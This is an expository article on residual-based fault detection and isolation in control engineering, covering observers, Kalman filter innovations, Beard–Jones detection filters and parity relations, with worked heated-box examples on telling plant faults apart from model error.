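# Residual-based fault detection and isolation as a precedent for detecting wrong dynamics models

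## What a residual is, and what it takes to reject a model

Fault detection and isolation is the branch of control engineering that deals with finding faults in running machines. Detection means deciding that something is wrong, and isolation means deciding which component is responsible. The simplest monitors sound an alarm when a pressure or temperature leaves its normal range. Model-based methods give a mathematical model of the machine the same commands the machine receives, then subtract the predicted sensor readings from the actual ones. Engineers call the difference the residual. If the model is right and nothing has broken, the residual stays near zero.

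The method dates from the early 1970s, and much of the first work concerned aircraft and spacecraft. In an MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), Beard designed filters whose error signal points in a different direction depending on which component has failed, so that a control system could reconfigure itself to compensate. The same year, Raman Mehra and John Peschon proposed statistical tests on the prediction errors of a Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for estimating a moving system's state from noisy measurements. Alan Willsky reviewed the field in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), a NASA report that the journal *Automatica* printed the following year.

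### Plant, fault, disturbance, noise

The plant is the physical system that someone wants to control and monitor. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020) divides it into actuators, a process and sensors. The input *u* is the command to the actuators, and the output *y* is the set of sensor readings. The state *x* is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant will do next. For a cart on a track, the state would be its position and speed. A monitor receives *u* and *y* but often has to infer *x*.

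Nyberg and Frisk, adapting a definition from a committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, define a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable or usual behaviour. Examples are a leak and a sensor that reads two degrees high. Strictly, a failure is a permanent loss of function, but Beard and other early writers also call faults failures. A disturbance is an unknown, uncontrolled input, such as a gust of wind. Noise is the small scatter that affects every measurement. Model error, or unmodelled dynamics, is behaviour of the healthy plant that the model leaves out or gets wrong.

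These boundaries are not sharp. Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, acknowledge that the distinction between disturbance and noise depends more on the problem than on the signals. A disturbance enters by few routes and has a large effect, so the designer tries to cancel it. Noise may enter by many routes with little effect, so the designer only bounds it or describes it with a probability distribution. They also count external disturbances and parameter variations among the possible sources of a fault, whereas Nyberg and Frisk keep disturbances separate. A deviation counts as a fault because someone has decided not to permit it, and no algorithm can infer that decision from the data.

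### The general model

Most of the theory starts from a pair of linear equations. With x⁺ for the state one time step later, they are:

x⁺ = A x + B u + E d + F f

y = C x + v + fₛ

The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, B how commands affect it, and C which combinations of states the sensors measure. The disturbance *d* enters through E, and a fault *f* in an actuator or the process enters through F. The last two terms, *v* and *fₛ*, are measurement noise and sensor faults. Sheikhi and colleagues use a fuller version that also includes noise in the first equation and lets inputs, faults and disturbances act directly on the output.

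In the equations, E d and F f each represent an unknown signal that enters through a known matrix. If the disturbance and the fault enter in the same way, no record of measurements, however long, is enough to tell them apart.

Faults written this way are additive, meaning that they add a signal to the equations regardless of the plant's state or input. Beard modelled a broken actuator as the commanded value plus an arbitrary function of time, and a broken sensor as the true reading plus another such function. A parameter fault, such as extra friction or a change of mass, changes the matrices. If A becomes A + ΔA, the plant departs from the prediction by ΔA x at each step (plus ΔB u, if B has changed too). This departure depends on the state and the input, so its effect can vanish when the plant is at rest and grow when the state or input is large.

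Model error has exactly the same form as a fault. If a coefficient is really 0.93 and the model has 0.90, the modeller may have made a mistake, or a part may have worn out after the model was built. The two cases differ in how the error arose, but once the part has worn out, their equations are identical.

Engineers can model the same fault in different ways. In a lecture printed in *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), published by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group, Willsky gives three ways to represent a faulty actuator: change the input matrix B (a dead actuator becomes a column of zeros), add a driving term, or raise the noise level. In his experience, detectors built for additive faults often caught parameter faults too, because a sensor with the wrong gain looks like a sensor with a bias that varies with the reading. He adds that the estimated size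 of the "bias" is then meaningless. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System* (1975), Bueno, Chow and colleagues had also concentrated on additive faults, choosing four simple ones and expecting the resulting detectors to pick up others, such as a sensor that goes dead. A detector can therefore raise a correct alarm with the wrong description of the fault, which is useful to an operator but makes it harder to tell whether the dynamics have changed.

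### A running example

The smallest useful plant has one state and one sensor:

x⁺ = 0.9 x + u,  y = x

The example in this section is a heated box, where *x* is its temperature above the surroundings and *u* is the heat added at each step. The box loses a tenth of *x* per step. Under a constant input of 1, it settles at *x* = 10, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. Some parts of the example use an observer, which is an algorithm that runs the model alongside the plant and corrects its estimate with the measurements. The observer's gain is 0.4.

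The simplest residual needs no observer. It compares each new reading with the prediction from the last one:

r = y⁺ − 0.9 y − u

Sheikhi and colleagues describe a similar first-order plant geometrically. At each moment, the values of *u*, *y* and *y⁺* give a point in three-dimensional space. All the points that a healthy plant can produce lie on one plane, and the residual is zero on the plane and non-zero off it. They require a good residual to stay at zero, leaving noise aside, for every input and disturbance when there is no fault, and to move when there is one. No residual for the heated box can meet both requirements if a draught enters the equation alongside the heater. The residual is then *d* + *f*, where *d* is the draught and *f* is the heater fault, and any processing that removed the draught would also remove the fault.

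### From residual to decision

Because of noise, a real residual is never exactly zero, so a monitor needs a rule for deciding when it is too large. Nyberg and Frisk treat this as a hypothesis test. The engineer reduces the residual to a test quantity, such as its average over a time window, and compares that quantity with a threshold. If the quantity exceeds the threshold, the monitor rejects the hypothesis "no fault" and raises an alarm. The monitor can err by raising an alarm when there is no fault (a false alarm) or by staying silent when there is one (a missed detection). Willsky's lecture describes every failure detector this way, as a generator of comparison signals followed by a decision mechanism.

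Suppose the sensor in the heated box is off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The healthy residual can then reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 on the residual itself never gives a false alarm. It also never detects a heater error smaller than 0.01. It always detects one larger than 0.39, and whether it detects an error between those sizes depends on the noise.

Nyberg and Frisk show the method's appeal in a small simulation in which an actuator fault begins at 7 seconds, grows, and disappears at 12. The fault is hard to see in plots of the plant's input and output, but the residual stays at zero until the fault begins and then clearly changes. However, the simulated plant matched its model perfectly, which no real plant does, and Nyberg and Frisk write that model accuracy is usually the major limit on performance. Diagnosis needs a more accurate model than control does, because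 a feedback controller keeps correcting for model errors, while a monitor runs in open loop and the errors go into the residual.

Some residuals accumulate modelling errors. Willsky compares a velocity sensor with the summed output of an accelerometer. If the conversion factor between the two is slightly off, the discrepancy grows with every sample, even though both instruments are working properly. Directly comparing two readings of the same quantity, with the same wrong factor, does not cause this build-up.

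### Why a safety guarantee needs the check

A controller with a safety guarantee comes with a proof that the plant will stay within certain limits, and that proof assumes a model of the plant. Suppose the box's temperature must never exceed 12. Under the model, a controller that never adds more heat than 12 − 0.9*x* keeps the next temperature at or below 12. Now suppose the true coefficient is 14/15, about 0.933, so the box holds heat better than the model assumes. At *x* = 12 the controller may add 1.2, and the next temperature is 12.4. The proof's reasoning is valid, but its model is wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though no component has reported a fault. A designer can add a margin for such errors, but choosing its size requires another assumption about the dynamics. A wrong model can also threaten stability. Beard's scheme redesigns the feedback after a component fails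 or the dynamics change, and must at least preserve closed-loop stability. He warns that serious stability problems can arise during a slow adjustment.

The residual at that step is 0.4, exactly the overshoot. That is a good reason to stop relying on the guarantee, but not yet a reason to think the coefficient caused the overshoot.

### One residual, several causes

The box starts at its settled value of 10, with *u* = 1 and no noise, and one thing goes wrong. The sizes in the table make the comparison exact.

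| What is wrong | Residual at the first step | Settled, with *u* = 1 | Settled, with *u* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater delivers 0.5 too much | 0.5 | y = 15, r = 0.5 | y = 25, r = 0.5 |
| Outside disturbance adds 0.5 | 0.5 | y = 15, r = 0.5 | y = 25, r = 0.5 |
| Sensor reads 5 too high | 5 | y = 15, r = 0.5 | y = 25, r = 0.5 |
| Coefficient changes from 0.9 to 14/15 | 0.33 | y = 15, r = 0.5 | y = 30, r = 1.0 |

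Once the box has settled under an input of 1, all four cases produce a reading of 15 and a residual of 0.5. So does a fifth case, in which the coefficient was 14/15 all along and the model was never right. The model's prediction assumes that the equation and its coefficient are correct, the sensor is accurate, the heater delivers the commanded input, and there is no draught. The residual shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

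Production cars have the same problem. Nyberg and Frisk describe an engine in which a lookup table estimates the air flow from manifold pressure and engine speed, while a sensor measures the flow directly. If the two values differ by enough, Nyberg and Frisk conclude that one of the three sensors is faulty or that there is a leak between the flow sensor and the cylinders. An inaccurate table could also cause the difference.

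Engineers also cannot avoid model error by giving up models. According to *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1983), all failure detection relies on relations among the measured variables. Even voting among three identical accelerometers depends on the assumption that all three measure the same thing. Willsky's lecture points out that a slightly misaligned accelerometer will disagree with the others even when it is working perfectly.

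More data can rule out some of these causes. Doubling the input separates the wrong coefficient from the additive causes, because the effect of a coefficient error grows with the temperature. This kind of deliberate probing is called active diagnosis. Beard mostly set it aside for systems in service, since test signals tend to disturb normal operation. The sensor bias produces a spike of 5 at the first step after the change, which identifies it if the monitor was already running and the bias came on suddenly. No amount of data from this one sensor can distinguish the heater from the draught.

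A small residual is also weak evidence that the model is correct. With the box at zero and no heat going in, any value of the coefficient predicts the next reading correctly. More generally, Beard showed that some changes to A, B and C only change the coordinates of the hidden state and, apart from a transient, cannot be detected from the inputs and outputs. Those changes do no lasting harm to predictions of *y*, but an untested coefficient can make them wrong once the plant moves to conditions where that coefficient matters.

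To reject the model in particular, the engineer needs information beyond the residual. If a technician has just calibrated the heater and the sensor, and no draught can add more than 0.1, then a settled residual of 0.5 rules out the coefficient 0.9. Control theorists call the formal version of this argument model invalidation. It proves that, if the model were correct, no disturbance and noise within the stated bounds could have produced the data. The conclusion depends on the calibration and the bounds being right.

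## Residuals from state observers

The one-step residual for the heated box starts each prediction from the last reading. That works only if the sensors measure every state, and on most plants they do not. A monitor must then estimate the hidden states before it can predict the next reading, and it usually does so with an observer. David Luenberger worked out the theory in the 1960s, and the standard form carries his name:

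x̂⁺ = A x̂ + B u + L (y − C x̂)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, C x̂ is the predicted reading, and the residual is r = y − C x̂. The first two terms on the right are the plant model. The last term corrects the estimate using the residual, scaled by the gain L. Without it, the error from a wrong starting guess would fade only as fast as the plant's own transients, and in an unstable plant it would grow.

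### The error equation

Let e = x − x̂ be the error in the estimate. Subtracting the observer from the general model of the plant gives:

e⁺ = (A − LC) e + E d + F f − L (v + fₛ)

r = C e + v + fₛ

The command *u* cancels because the plant and the model receive the same one. A plant is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs determines its state. For such a plant, the designer can choose L to give A − LC any eigenvalues, provided complex ones come in conjugate pairs. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that one component of the error halves at each step. Kant (2026), in *State Observers with Prescribed Output Error Bounds*, derives the continuous-time version and shows that a stable observer keeps the error within a bound proportional to the largest disturbance once the starting error has died away.

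An actuator or process fault *f* affects the residual only through *e*. A sensor fault *fₛ* appears directly in *r* and also corrupts the estimate through the term −L fₛ, which can cancel part of the direct effect. Model error adds ΔA x + ΔB u to the first equation, so *e* then depends on the state and the command.

### The heated box with an observer

With a gain of 0.4, the factor in the error equation is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Suppose the box is at 10 with a correct estimate and no noise, and one of three things goes wrong at step 0: the sensor starts to read 2 too high, the heater starts to deliver 0.2 too much, or the coefficient changes from 0.9 to 0.92. In the last case, assume the input also drops from 1 to 0.8, which keeps the temperature at 10.

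| Step | Sensor bias of 2 | Heater bias of 0.2 | Coefficient 0.92, at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Settled | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sensor bias makes the residual jump by 2, and the excess over 0.4 then halves at each step. By the end, the estimate has moved 1.6 towards the bad reading, which is 80% of the bias. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm would sound for four readings. The residual would then be back within limits with the sensor still reading 2 too high, and a monitor that does not store its alarms would show no fault.

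The heater and coefficient columns agree at every step because a coefficient error at constant temperature acts as a constant extra input. As with the one-step residual, only the initial jump identifies the sensor fault, and a bias that grew over a hundred steps would not produce that jump.

### Choosing the gain

A different gain would not separate the three causes. For any stable gain L, all three residuals settle at 0.2 / (0.1 + L). The reason is that the observer's residual is a filtered copy of the one-step residual. Writing ρ for the one-step residual, y⁺ − 0.9 y − u, a line of algebra gives:

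r⁺ = (0.9 − L) r + ρ

With L = 0.9 the two are identical. A smaller gain smooths ρ over a longer period, but adds no information to it.

| Gain | Settled residual, all three causes | Share of a sensor bias that remains | Steps to come within 10% of the settled value (heater bias) | Residual's standard deviation, if the sensor noise has 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 22 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 4 | 0.11 |
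| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10% | 1 | 0.13 |

A low gain makes small, persistent faults stand out from sensor noise, but they take a long time to appear. An error in the starting estimate takes just as long to fade. A low gain also magnifies the coefficient error by the same factor as the heater fault. A high gain responds quickly but leaves only a small residual afterwards. Kant adds that high-gain observers can produce large, brief swings in the estimate, known as peaking, and are more sensitive to measurement noise.

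In *Fault diagnosis II*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Bergamo, Mazzoleni says observers are more robust to modelling errors because they feed the measurements back. The table only partly supports this. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.4 cuts the effect of the coefficient error from 2.0 to 0.4, but it cuts the effect of the heater fault by the same factor, so the fault is no easier to distinguish from the model error. The benefit is clearer for a plant that accumulates its input, such as a box that loses no heat. An uncorrected model would drift away from such a plant indefinitely, and even a weak correction stops the drift.

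Kant's own design suppresses the residual further. Whenever the residual reaches a preset bound, the observer resets its estimate to reduce the residual. In simulation, the residual stayed within the bound, while that of an ordinary observer with the same gain exceeded it. This suits a controller that acts on the estimate. A fault monitor using the same observer would have to track the resets, because the residual could never cross a threshold set above the bound.

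### Kalman filter innovations

The Kalman filter is an observer that computes its gain from the variance of the sensor noise, R, and the variance of the process noise, which is the random disturbance added to the state at each step. This gain minimises the average squared error of the estimate. For the heated box, the best steady gain is 0.4 when the variance of the process noise is 0.44R.

Engineers call the residual of a Kalman filter the innovation, because it is the part of a new reading that the earlier readings could not predict. If the model is right, the innovations have zero mean and are white, so each is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If they were correlated, a filter could use the earlier innovations to predict the next one and have a smaller error than the Kalman filter, which is impossible because the Kalman filter is already the best linear filter. The covariance of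 the innovations is also known in advance and equals C P Cᵀ + R, where P is the covariance of the error in the predicted state.

In the box, successive innovations share the error *e*, which contributes +0.5P to their covariance. The sensor noise *v* contributes −0.4R because the observer has already fed that noise into its estimate. At the stated noise levels, P = 0.8R, so the two contributions cancel exactly. The variance of the innovation is 1.8R.

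The cancellation requires correct noise levels as well as correct dynamics. If the box has no process noise, the same filter produces innovations with a correlation of about −0.24 from one step to the next and a variance of 1.21R instead of 1.8R. A whiteness test would eventually reject this model, even though its coefficient of 0.9 is correct. The same problem occurs in practice because engineers often simplify the model to save computation, which makes the innovations correlated even when the plant is healthy. Innovation tests therefore check the dynamics, the noise model and the absence of faults together.

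### The Beard–Jones detection filter

A plant with several sensors gives a residual with several components, so the residual has a direction as well as a size. In Beard's thesis, the designer chooses the filter gain to control that direction. Beard contrasted this with state estimation, where the designer tries to suppress all errors. He wrote that a filter designed that way would not be a successful detection filter "except by mere coincidence". Harold Jones developed the theory further in another MIT thesis, and the design is now usually called the Beard–Jones filter.

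Two heated boxes sit side by side, each with its own heater and sensor. At each step, a box keeps 0.8 of its temperature, passes 0.1 to its neighbour and loses 0.1 to the surroundings. Heater 1 now delivers 0.2 too much at each step. An ordinary observer that corrects each estimate with 0.4 times its own residual starts with a residual of (0.2, 0). The heat exchange in the error equation then carries part of the error to the second box, so the residual changes direction and settles at about (0.34, 0.06).

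The detection filter prevents this by choosing L so that A − LC is 0.5 times the identity matrix, which removes the heat exchange from the error equation. The residual then starts at (0.2, 0) and settles at (0.4, 0). It stays along the first axis however the fault in heater 1 varies over time, and a fault in heater 2 produces a residual along the second axis, so the direction identifies the faulty heater. The size of the residual is a smoothed record of the fault.

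A sensor fault can make the residual change direction over time. If sensor 1 reads 2 too high, the residual starts at (2, 0), the direction of a fault in heater 1, and then moves to (0.8, −0.4). Beard found that, in general, a sensor fault confines the residual only to a plane. With two sensors, that plane is the whole residual space, so the residual's direction at any one moment cannot rule out a sensor fault.

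A change in the dynamics produces a residual in a fixed direction, but a fault may produce the same direction. If the heat-retention coefficient of box 1 changes, the extra term is proportional to the temperature of box 1 and points along the first axis, just as a fault in heater 1 does. Beard's analysis distinguishes such cases by how the size of the residual varies over time. The size follows a smoothed copy of one of the states if an entry in A has changed, or of one of the commands if an entry in B has changed. An actuator fault can follow any pattern, including either of these. The direction therefore narrows the search to one equation of the model, but deciding whether that equation is wrong or its actuator is broken requires further argument.

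Beard proved that a filter exists for any single fault direction, with almost complete freedom to choose the eigenvalues, exactly when the plant is observable. Handling several faults with one filter takes more. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Beard-Jones Filter*, from Flinders University, lists two conditions to check first:

- **Output separability.** The faults must produce linearly independent directions in the measurements. If an actuator fault *fᵢ* shows up in the sensors after one step, its direction is C Fᵢ, where Fᵢ is the column of F through which it enters. If it takes longer to show up, the first non-zero vector among C A Fᵢ, C A² Fᵢ and so on takes its place.
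- **Mutual detectability.** One gain must fix all the directions and still leave the designer in control of every eigenvalue.

Mutual detectability can fail when the plant has a third box that has no sensor and exchanges heat with the first two. Fixing the directions for heaters 1 and 2 then determines every entry of the gain, so the designer cannot change one eigenvalue of A − LC. This eigenvalue equals the coefficient by which the hidden box retains its own heat. If the coefficient is 0.8, the filter works, but part of its error fades slowly. If the hidden box contains a self-heating reaction and the coefficient is 1.1, the filter is unstable, even though an ordinary observer for the same plant could be stable. Beard showed that these fixed eigenvalues depend only on the plant and the chosen set of faults. The remedy is to move some faults to a separate filter, which requires running several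 observers in parallel.

When several faults occur at once, the residual is a sum of their directions. Sheikhi and colleagues note that directional residuals handle this case less easily than a set of separate filters does.

### Residuals under feedback control

With an exact model, the controller has no effect on the residual, because *u* cancels from the error equation. Engineers can therefore design the observer and the controller separately. With an inexact model, the terms ΔA x + ΔB u remain in the error equation, so the controller affects the residual through *x* and *u*.

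Suppose a controller holds the sensor reading in the single-box example at exactly 10. With the sensor bias of 2, the true temperature is 8 and the command settles at 0.8. With either the heater bias of 0.2 or the coefficient of 0.92, the true temperature is 10 and the command again settles at 0.8. The residual is 0.4 in all three cases. Because the settled data are identical, neither the observer nor any other method could use them to tell the cases apart. The residual still shows that something is wrong, which an operator watching only the temperature reading would miss.

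Feedback can also hide model errors completely. Suppose the controller applies u = −0.5x, and the true plant is x⁺ = 0.92x + 1.04u, while the model has coefficients of 0.9 and 1. The plant and the model differ by 0.02x + 0.04u, which is zero at every step under this control law. The residual therefore stays at exactly zero as long as the control law is in place, even though both coefficients are wrong. If someone retunes the controller, or it reaches the limit of the heater, the errors appear in the predictions at once.

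Beard described this problem in general terms, noting that simple feedback laws can tie the inputs and outputs together so closely that the data no longer determine the plant's coefficients. For a plant with one input, one output and *n* states, he found that a periodic input with at least *n* distinct frequencies is enough to determine them, provided that the model has no redundant states. In the example, adding a small sine wave *s* to the command leaves an extra term of 0.04 *s*, which shows up in the residual.

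Another approach is to model the plant and its controller together. Mazzoleni describes a test rig on which engineers wore down the ball screw of an electromechanical aircraft actuator until the screw began to jam briefly. They estimated a model of the whole position loop, from commanded to measured position, and built the residual from it. They tuned the smoothing of the residual and the length of the data window to minimise a weighted count of false and missed alarms. Modelling the whole loop removes the need for a separate model of the motor and screw. However, the model is valid only for that controller, and engineers cannot tell from the residual whether the motor or the control software has changed.

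### Nonlinear plants

These equations assume a linear plant. Early methods for nonlinear plants used a linear approximation around an operating point. The extended Kalman filter recalculates the approximation around the current estimate at every step. In both cases the approximation error enters the residual, so even a perfect nonlinear model does not give exactly white innovations.

In 2001, Claudio De Persis and Alberto Isidori gave geometric conditions under which an observer's residual responds to one fault and no others. Sheikhi and colleagues call this work seminal but say the designs can be complex enough to need pencil-and-paper calculation, which makes them hard to apply to large plants.

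Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025), in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation*, give conditions under which a linear filter can generate residuals for a nonlinear plant. The filter's internal state *z* tracks some function T of the plant's state. When T satisfies their conditions, the difference between *z* and T obeys an exactly linear equation and decays at a rate set by the filter's eigenvalues. For detection alone, such a filter exists if some linear combination of the outputs and their time derivatives, with constant weights, is always zero on the healthy plant. If further conditions hold, the filter can also be made insensitive to disturbances that enter the equations in known ways, as unknown-input observers are.

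The 2025 design also estimates the size of the fault, which makes the conditions stricter. The designer must know beforehand whether the fault will be a step, a ramp or some other standard shape, and can choose the eigenvalues freely for a step but not for a ramp. Venkateswaran and Kravaris tested the design on a simulated reactor with a heat-producing reaction, where it detected, distinguished and estimated faults in the cooling system and in a chemical sensor. The simulation does not show how well the filter would work on a real reactor that departs from its model.

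A simplified reactor shows where the linearity comes from. The reaction consumes reactant and releases heat in proportion, at a rate that is a strongly nonlinear function of temperature and concentration. If the flow is constant and sensors measure both temperature and concentration, a weighted sum of the two obeys a linear equation in which the rate cancels out. A residual built on that sum responds to a cooling fault. It uses no formula for the reaction rate, so it stays at zero if the formula in the controller's model is wrong.

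## Parity relations between measured signals

A parity relation is an equation among measured inputs and outputs that holds whenever the model is right, whatever state the plant is in. It cancels the hidden state by algebra instead of estimating it, much as the reactor residual cancels the reaction rate. According to Farges's University of Bordeaux course *Fault Detection and Isolation*, the name comes from the parity bits that computers add to data to reveal transmission errors.

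### Several sensors at one instant

The simplest parity relations compare sensors at a single moment, which engineers call direct redundancy. Leaving noise aside, healthy sensors read y = C x, where x is the system's state. If a row of weights w satisfies w C = 0, then w y is zero for every state, and a nonzero value means a sensor is wrong. For two thermometers in the same box, the weights (1, −1) give the residual y₁ − y₂. Suitable weights exist whenever the number of sensors exceeds the rank of C.

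Farges gives an example with five sensors and three states, which leaves two independent relations, 2y₁ − y₃ = 0 and y₁ + y₂ − y₅ = 0. Neither contains y₄, so no combination of them does. The fourth sensor weights the first and third states differently, while each of the other sensors weights them equally, so the others can't be used to check it. A fault in the fourth sensor is therefore undetectable, even though the plant has two more sensors than states.

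The matrices A and B do not appear in these relations, so direct redundancy cannot reveal an actuator fault and provides no evidence about the dynamics.

### One sensor over time

To test the dynamics, a monitor must compare readings from different times, which is called temporal redundancy. Over three successive readings, a healthy plant without noise gives:

y(k−2) = C x(k−2)

y(k−1) = C A x(k−2) + C B u(k−2)

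y(k) = C A² x(k−2) + C A B u(k−2) + C B u(k−1)

Stacking the readings into one tall vector Y, and the commands into U, turns this into a single equation:

Y = O x + H U + terms for faults, disturbances and noise

Here *x* is the state at the start of the window, O is the stack C, CA, CA², and H holds the coefficients of the commands. The designer picks a row *w* with w O = 0 and computes:

r = w (Y − H U)

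The state drops out, leaving only the effects of faults, disturbances and noise. If a disturbance enters by a known route, *w* can sometimes cancel it too, but Farges notes that plants rarely meet the condition for this. Chow and Willsky published the stacking scheme in 1984, along with a way to choose *w* when the model is uncertain.

For the heated box and two readings, O is the column (1, 0.9). The weights (−0.9, 1) cancel it, and the residual is:

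r = y(k) − 0.9 y(k−1) − u(k−1)

This is the one-step residual again. The method becomes more useful when a state has no sensor. Take the two coupled boxes, which each keep 0.8 of their temperature and pass 0.1 to the other, and remove the sensor from the second. Three readings from the first box are now enough to eliminate both temperatures:

r = y₁(k) − 1.6 y₁(k−1) + 0.63 y₁(k−2) − u₁(k−1) + 0.8 u₁(k−2) − 0.1 u₂(k−2)

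Doing without the second sensor makes the residual much less sensitive. A constant excess of 0.2 from heater 1 shifts it by only 0.04, while sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives it a standard deviation of 0.2. With the second sensor back in place, a shorter relation is available:

r = y₁(k) − 0.8 y₁(k−1) − 0.1 y₂(k−1) − u₁(k−1)

The same heater fault now shifts the residual by the full 0.2, against a noise level of 0.13. The shorter relation also contains only the coefficients of the first box, so an error in the model of the second box cannot affect it. Frisk makes this point with a similar two-stage plant in his Linköping doctoral thesis, *Residual Generation for Fault Diagnosis* (2001), though he adds that a simpler relation does not always depend less on the model. A short relation also helps someone checking dynamics because a violation leaves fewer coefficients that could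 be wrong.

Eliminating the state also eliminates any fault whose effect on the measurements looks like that of a different state. If the box lost no heat, its relation would be y(k) − y(k−1) − u(k−1), and a constant sensor bias would cancel out after the first step. Farges calls such faults weakly detectable because they affect the residual only temporarily.

### The link with observers

With a gain of 0.9, the observer for the heated box gives the same residual as the parity relation, because its next estimate depends only on the last reading and command: 0.9 x̂ + u + 0.9 (y − x̂) = 0.9 y + u. For a larger observable plant with *n* states, the designer can choose L so that every eigenvalue of A − LC is zero. Any error in the estimate then disappears within *n* steps, and the residual depends only on a finite window of data.

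Other observers never quite forget. With a gain of 0.4, and ρ again for the one-step residual, the observer's residual is:

r(k) = ρ(k) + 0.5 ρ(k−1) + 0.25 ρ(k−2) + …

The series is infinite, but its first four terms contain everything except 6% of the residual from four steps earlier. A parity relation over five readings therefore reproduces this observer almost exactly.

The correspondence between observer and parity-space designs holds for linear plants in general. Magni and Mouyon (1994), in *On residual generation by observer and parity space approaches*, showed that the two designs require solving similar equations. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, proved that a full set of finite-window residuals unaffected by the healthy plant's behaviour must have the parity form. For nonlinear plants that satisfy certain conditions,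 Venkateswaran and Kravaris give formulas that turn a set of parity weights into a filter with freely chosen eigenvalues.

However, some ways of computing equivalent residuals are better than others. Frisk tried two design methods on a model of a Swedish fighter-jet engine with 26 states, eight sensors, and time constants that differed by a factor of about 100,000. He wanted relations among the sensors that were unaffected by faults in four actuators. His own method produced four basic relations, and the simplest led to a filter with four states. The basic Chow–Willsky scheme produced 211 candidates, many of them combinations of one another. The representative candidate he examined responded at least as strongly to the actuator faults as to the sensor faults because of numerical errors in the design.

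The correspondence between parity relations and observers is also weaker for nonlinear plants. In continuous time, a parity relation contains derivatives of the measurements, which are seldom available. For a linear plant, low-pass filtering the relation removes the need for these derivatives and produces an observer-like residual. Frisk points out that this does not work in general for nonlinear relations.

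### How long the window should be

For a system with n states, a window of L readings from each of m sensors gives at least Lm − n independent relations. The window must be long enough to give at least one relation. Farges recommends lengthening it from that minimum until the residual responds strongly enough to faults relative to disturbances.

For the heated box, longer windows only combine copies of the one-step relation, but combining them averages out noise. The table assumes a constant heater fault of 0.2, sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no process noise, and the best weights for that fault.

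| Readings in window | Independent relations | Shift in residual, in standard deviations of its noise | Faults missed, at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 26% |
| 5 | 4 | 6.6 | about 0.001% |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | practically none |

These figures apply once the fault has lasted for the whole window. One reading after the fault begins, the ten-reading residual has shifted by 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 1.5 for the two-reading residual. After three readings, the ten-reading residual has shifted by 5.1, so the delay is short in this case. A brief glitch also affects the residual for longer when the window is long. A long window requires more computation too, since each new residual uses every reading and command in the window, whereas an observer stores only its current estimate.

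A longer window does not help distinguish this heater fault from a true coefficient of 0.92 with the box held at 10, because every figure in the table would be the same in both cases.

### The probability of a wrong diagnosis

Early parity designs ignored noise when choosing the weights. In *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, Gustafsson (2005) simulates an electric motor in which two residuals identify faults perfectly without noise but become hard to read with even a little. He rescales the residual vector so that its noise has the same size in every direction. Each fault then moves the residual along its own direction, by a distance measured in standard deviations of the noise. The monitor raises an alarm when the residual is long enough, and identifies the fault whose direction is nearest to the residual's.

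The chance of a mistake follows from the geometry. With two faults and a two-dimensional residual, the probability of naming fault *i* when fault *j* has occurred is:

P = Q(m sin(θ/2))

Here *m* is the distance that fault *j* moves the residual, θ is the angle between the two fault directions, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. A fault that moves the residual by four standard deviations has a 0.2% chance of misdiagnosis if the directions are at right angles, and a 24% chance if they are 20 degrees apart. With more than two faults, Gustafsson's formula is an approximation.

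For the motor, the two faults were an offset in the input voltage and an offset in the velocity sensor. With a window of two readings, the chance of confusing them was 0.5%, and a third reading made it very small. Replacing the velocity sensor with a cheaper one with ten times the noise variance raised the chance for two readings to 5%. A designer can therefore weigh a better sensor against a longer window before building anything.

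Gustafsson's second example, a model of an F-16's vertical motion, had five states, three sensors and six possible faults. With a window of three readings, he calculated a 40% chance of mistaking a fault in the forward-acceleration actuator for one in the speed sensor, because their directions were almost parallel. An offset in the altitude sensor could not be detected, because nothing else measured absolute altitude and the model behaves the same at any height.

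All these probabilities assume that the model is right. The possible results are "no fault" and the faults on the list, which does not include "wrong dynamics". Gustafsson also suggests cancelling an alarm if the residual points far from every known fault direction, since noise is then the more likely cause. That rule would work poorly for monitoring the dynamics, because an unanticipated model error could also produce such a residual.

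### Relations estimated from data

Engineers can also estimate parity relations from recordings of the healthy plant, without equations for it. For the heated box, the healthy values of *u*, *y* and *y⁺* lie near a plane. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these values vary least, which is perpendicular to the plane. The components of this direction are the weights of the parity relation. The same procedure works with longer windows and more sensors.

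Gustafsson compared this approach with parity relations from the motor's known model and from a model estimated from data. He set each threshold to give about 5% false alarms on fault-free data. All three methods detected faults almost equally well, though those using more prior knowledge did slightly better.

In one setting, principal component analysis did better than the true model. Gustafsson had set the algorithm to keep four residual directions instead of the two that the model justified, and he concluded that the extra directions were almost parity relations. But the false alarm rate was 6.2%, compared with 5.2% for the true model. The signals may also have varied little in the extra directions only because of how the motor was running during the recording. If so, the residual could grow and cause a false alarm when the motor moved to a new operating point.

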